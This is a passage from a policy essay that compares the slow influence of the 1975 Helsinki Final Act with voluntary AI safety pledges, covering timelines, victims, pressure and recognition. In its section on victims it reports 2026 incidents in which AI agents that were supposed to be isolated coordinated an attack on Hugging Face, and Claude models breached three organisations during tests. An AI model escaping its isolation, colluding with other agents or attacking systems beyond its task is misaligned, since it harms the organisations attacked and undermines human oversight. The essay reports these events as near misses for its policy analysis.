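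Campaigners have also extended the Helsinki agenda to AI. The International Peace Bureau's *The Helsinki +50 People's declaration on common security and human rights* counts autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and "AI-driven inequality" among the threats to fundamental freedoms. Decode39's *OSCE pushes for balanced AI governance* describes the OSCE's parliamentary assembly as a possible place to coordinate AI policy, but China is not an OSCE member.

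Other writers prefer different precedents. Guiao, in *Is the Paris AI Declaration as vulnerable as the climate accord?*, compares the 2025 summit statement with the Paris climate agreement, which the United States left even though it had a clear numerical goal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) looks to the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons because they provide for inspections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the objections to a nuclear-style agency for AI. Two of them also apply to the Helsinki comparison: that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, and that governments have had no shared shock like Hiroshima.

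Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht, objects to nonbinding pledges more generally. She told Courthouse News that a 2023 pledge on military AI "produces extra language that further obscures a way toward a legally binding instrument". The Final Act did not obscure the way to binding human-rights law, because the UN covenants were already written. AI has much less binding law, so her worry is more serious for AI pledges.

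### The calendar

Gorbachev took power nine years and seven months after the Final Act was signed, and the Berlin Wall opened just over fourteen years after the signing. The table shows the dates that fall at the same intervals after the Bletchley summit.

| Event | Time since the Final Act | Same interval from Bletchley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orlov announces the Moscow group | 9 months | August 2024 |
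| The Belgrade meeting opens | 2 years 2 months | January 2026 |
| The Madrid meeting closes | 8 years 1 month | December 2031 |
| Gorbachev takes power | 9 years 7 months | June 2033 |
| The Vienna meeting closes | 13 years 5 months | April 2037 |
| The Berlin Wall opens | 14 years 3 months | February 2038 |

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, four years and four months after Bletchley. The same interval after Helsinki ends in December 1979, when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan and the KGB was still arresting monitors. If AI systems start doing most of the work of improving AI on that schedule, a promise that needs a decade to take effect will come too late to influence how that happens. OpenAI's date may slip, and an automated researcher would not necessarily be dangerous.

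Slower forecasts leave plenty of time for a delayed effect. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Under its demanding definition, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance of this before 2100 and, if it does happen by then, gave 2050 as the median year. A delay as long as Helsinki's would end about twelve years before that. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Even before AGI, a weaker system could help someone build a biological weapon.

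The cost of delay depends on how likely a disaster is each year. If that chance is h, and the promise takes L years to work, the chance that it works before any disaster is

(1 − h)^L

The two values of h below are invented.

| Time the promise takes to work | Chance it is in time if h = 2% | Chance it is in time if h = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 months (Seoul to California's SB 53) | 97% | 87% |
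| 9 years 7 months (Final Act to Gorbachev) | 82% | 36% |
| 14 years 3 months (Final Act to the Berlin Wall) | 75% | 22% |

The first row best answers the argument from time. California turned the promise to publish a safety framework into law sixteen months after Seoul, and New York followed three months later. Other nonbinding wording has also spread quickly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds only one binding instrument among the international texts on AI, but notes that the EU's AI Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system. K4D's *Shaping the Future of AI* reports that all 36 OECD members at the time and eight other countries had adopted that definition. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds that Chinese frameworks, like the laws in California and New York, require developers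 to report serious incidents quickly.

These changes came fast partly because they were easy to make. A government gives up very little by adopting a shared definition, and the American laws left out the more demanding promise to stop. After Helsinki, the Soviet Union similarly cut the price of an exit visa within about two years but took more than thirteen to accept that citizens could monitor its conduct.

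The ten-year delay after Helsinki depended on when three elderly general secretaries died, however, and other nonbinding texts need not take that long to matter. The United States will have a new president in January 2029, and a company board can replace a chief executive in a day, so a leader who wants to use an old AI promise could arrive much sooner than Gorbachev did. But the promise has to last until then. Soviet leaders left theirs in place for a decade, whereas Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause within two and a half years of making it.

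### Victims who can testify

People who suffered repression became witnesses for the Helsinki groups, and their cases lasted for years. Orlov spent more than nine years in prison, camp and exile, and Western diplomats could raise his case at every meeting.

The gravest AI risks may produce nobody like him. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, it will be too late to prevent it by the time the first victims appear. Until then, campaigners can only point to people who might die. If the chance of disaster is 2 percent a year, there is an 82 percent chance that a decade passes without one, and by then many politicians would probably regard the warnings as exaggerated. A low yearly risk therefore gives the promise more time to work, but it also leaves fewer victims to remind people of it.

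Near misses could fill the gap. In this invented example, if serious accidents were ten times as common as disasters, the chance of at least one in a decade would be 89 percent. The break-ins that AI developers disclosed in 2026 are real examples of near misses. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that its platform had been attacked that month, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

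Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

So there were victims, and at least one of them spoke before the developer knew what had happened. The incidents also match a warning in the Seoul ministers' text, which named evading human oversight as a sign of severe risk. A delegate at a summit could quote that sentence and ask what governments have done about it since 2024.

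But these victims differ from Soviet prisoners in ways that make lasting pressure less likely. They were organisations with their own security staff and lawyers, the attacks ended within days, and much of the evidence was in the developers' own records. The House of Commons committee that took up the Hugging Face attack did not need the Seoul text to ask its question. An incident can create pressure without an old declaration, so the declaration may get little of the credit even if policy changes.

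Some near misses are invisible to the public. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. If that is accurate, the best witnesses to it are officials with security clearances.

AI already harms ordinary people too. Oweke writes in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global* that cancer-detection systems trained on data from rich countries still misdiagnose patients across the Global South, and that nobody is accountable to the populations affected. There could be a great many such patients, but they may never learn that software was involved, whereas a Soviet applicant knew which office had refused the application. These patients would also find little to quote in the Seoul companies' promises, which concern severe risks from the most advanced models. The Paris and New Delhi declarations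 are closer to their concerns but promise too little for a patient to base a complaint on.

### Who would apply the pressure

Western governments pressed a rival to keep promises that they could easily keep themselves. The United States did not require exit visas, so it gave up nothing by demanding that Moscow issue them. Western compliance also did not depend on Soviet compliance, because letting Americans travel remained a good policy even when Russians could not travel.

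Promises to restrain AI are different because every government with a serious AI industry would have to apply them at home. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. A US official who accuses a Chinese company of releasing an unsafe model can expect a reply that cites OpenAI and Hugging Face. Soviet delegates at Belgrade answered criticism by pointing to American racism, but that did not make it harder for Washington to keep naming prisoners.

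This objection applies to some AI promises more than others. A government gains from knowing whether its country's models can help terrorists make a pathogen, even if no other government tests for it. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with such work. American and Chinese officials would compare how they assess and reduce specific dangers, and neither would make its own testing conditional on the other's. That seems workable for tests and incident reports, but it would not help with a promise to stop, because a country that stopped alone could fall behind.

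Writers on US–China talks disagree about whether to use economic pressure. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow down that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore wants the United States to be ready to restrict trade to get a deal that slows both sides. This approach resembles the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which had a mixed record, more than the Final Act.

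The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that AI safety should be kept separate from the economic contest and out of any package deal, partly because commentators close to the Chinese state already suspect that safety talks are a way to contain China. Separation would protect the talks from the next quarrel over chips or tariffs. But the CSCE was a package deal, and Moscow made some of its concessions to get what it wanted in another part of the package. Separate talks can probably produce useful exchanges of information, but neither government would have an obvious reason to keep a burdensome promise made there.

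The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talks without a signed agreement. It points out that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, which each side can count on the other's ships. That is a good reason to avoid a treaty with numerical limits, but if governments sign nothing, their critics will have no commitments to hold them to later.

If the two AI powers won't press each other consistently, the European Union might. It is in some ways closest to the West of 1975, because it has few frontier developers and would lose relatively little if others had to slow down. Bayer (2025), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, wants the EU to lead a new international body, citing its regulatory experience and global credibility. But because the EU has relatively little to lose, American companies can easily dismiss its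 complaints as protectionism. Guiao also notes that the EU dropped a planned directive to help consumers sue over AI harms, and that its technology commissioner cited competitiveness. Where the AI Act applies, the EU can fine developers, so it has less need to shame them.

Smaller countries have many votes but little leverage. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, count 118 countries that existing international initiatives on AI leave out. They cite figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have no such centres. A government that depends on renting this capacity may hesitate to criticise the owners. Camelli and de Mooij warn that smaller states could end up negotiating with companies as well as other governments.

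They want to use the UN's Global Dialogue to build a single "roadmap" with six annexes, covering subjects such as model testing and access to computing power. This might let poorer countries support common safety tests in return for data centres, much as the West agreed to a summit in return for Basket III. But the UN set up the Dialogue as a yearly, two-day meeting without negotiations, and gave it no new money from the regular budget. The second meeting is due in May 2027. For such a trade to happen, governments would have to turn the Dialogue into a negotiation, and rich countries would have to want the safety tests enough to pay for data centres.

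Legislatures are better placed to hold AI companies to their promises. The US Congress created the Helsinki Commission over the administration's objections, and British members of parliament have already questioned ministers about Google. Legislatures can also pass laws that bind AI companies, a power Congress never had over the Soviet Union. Once a legislature passes such a law, it needs the voluntary promise only as a first draft of the law. The promise matters more when legislators are deadlocked or the developer is in another country.

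Insurers and investors could act as sponsors even if they don't care about summits. An insurer that would have to pay for the next break-in has a reason to demand that a developer follow its own safety framework, and could charge more if the developer doesn't. Investors in a listed company can sue over misleading statements, possibly including those about safety. Both would care mainly about losses that someone could claim from the company. They would have little interest in a promise to prevent a catastrophe so large that no insurer or shareholder could recover the money. An insurer might also keep what it learned confidential.

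### Who needs recognition

Brezhnev needed other governments to attend his summit and accept the map of Europe, and no one else could give him that. Few of the people who make AI promises depend on others in this way.

AI companies want to appear responsible because it helps them recruit staff, win government contracts and argue against strict laws. They also like to be present when governments discuss AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) observes that corporate leaders now take part in these meetings. So far, though, companies have received this recognition whether or not they kept earlier promises. Mistral, for example, missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework but was still able to sign the Paris Call.

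A summit host could change this by inviting only companies that had published a framework and reported on how they followed it. Western governments did something similar at the Vienna meeting, where they refused to agree to a conference in Moscow until the Soviet government freed prisoners. Such a condition would probably work on a company that values being photographed beside a president, but other companies could stay away and lose very little, because their customers mostly choose models on capability and price.

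The United States needs recognition least. American companies build many of the best models, and the government refused to sign the Paris statement without any obvious penalty. But it wants information about its main rival, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the proposed incident channel as a move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The United States therefore has a reason to keep the channel open, but little reason to care what other signatories think of its record.

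China's position is closer to Brezhnev's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concludes that Beijing supports the new China AI Safety and Development Association mainly to participate globally. The government has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and backed the UN's new bodies. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that the world must keep AI under human control, and other governments can quote that statement back to him.

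The resemblance is limited because Brezhnev could not create a substitute for Western acceptance, whereas China can found its own organisation, fill it with friendly governments and get much of the status it wants without letting anyone review its safety record. China's leaders also know how the Soviet Union ended. Brezhnev's colleagues could assume in 1975 that the clauses on sovereignty would protect them, but a government invited to a "Helsinki process" today has good reason to read the human-rights history first and insist on vaguer wording. However, China has less to fear from keeping a promise to test for biological weapons, because such testing does not threaten one-party rule as a free press would.

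Chinese companies have already made promises that outsiders can check. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen others signed safety commitments whose wording is very similar to the Seoul text, according to another Carnegie Endowment (2025) article. They promised to have testers look for severe threats and to be open about their models' abilities and limits. Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, counted only five of ten leading Chinese developers that had published safety test results with any of their releases over the past year, according to the Korea Times.
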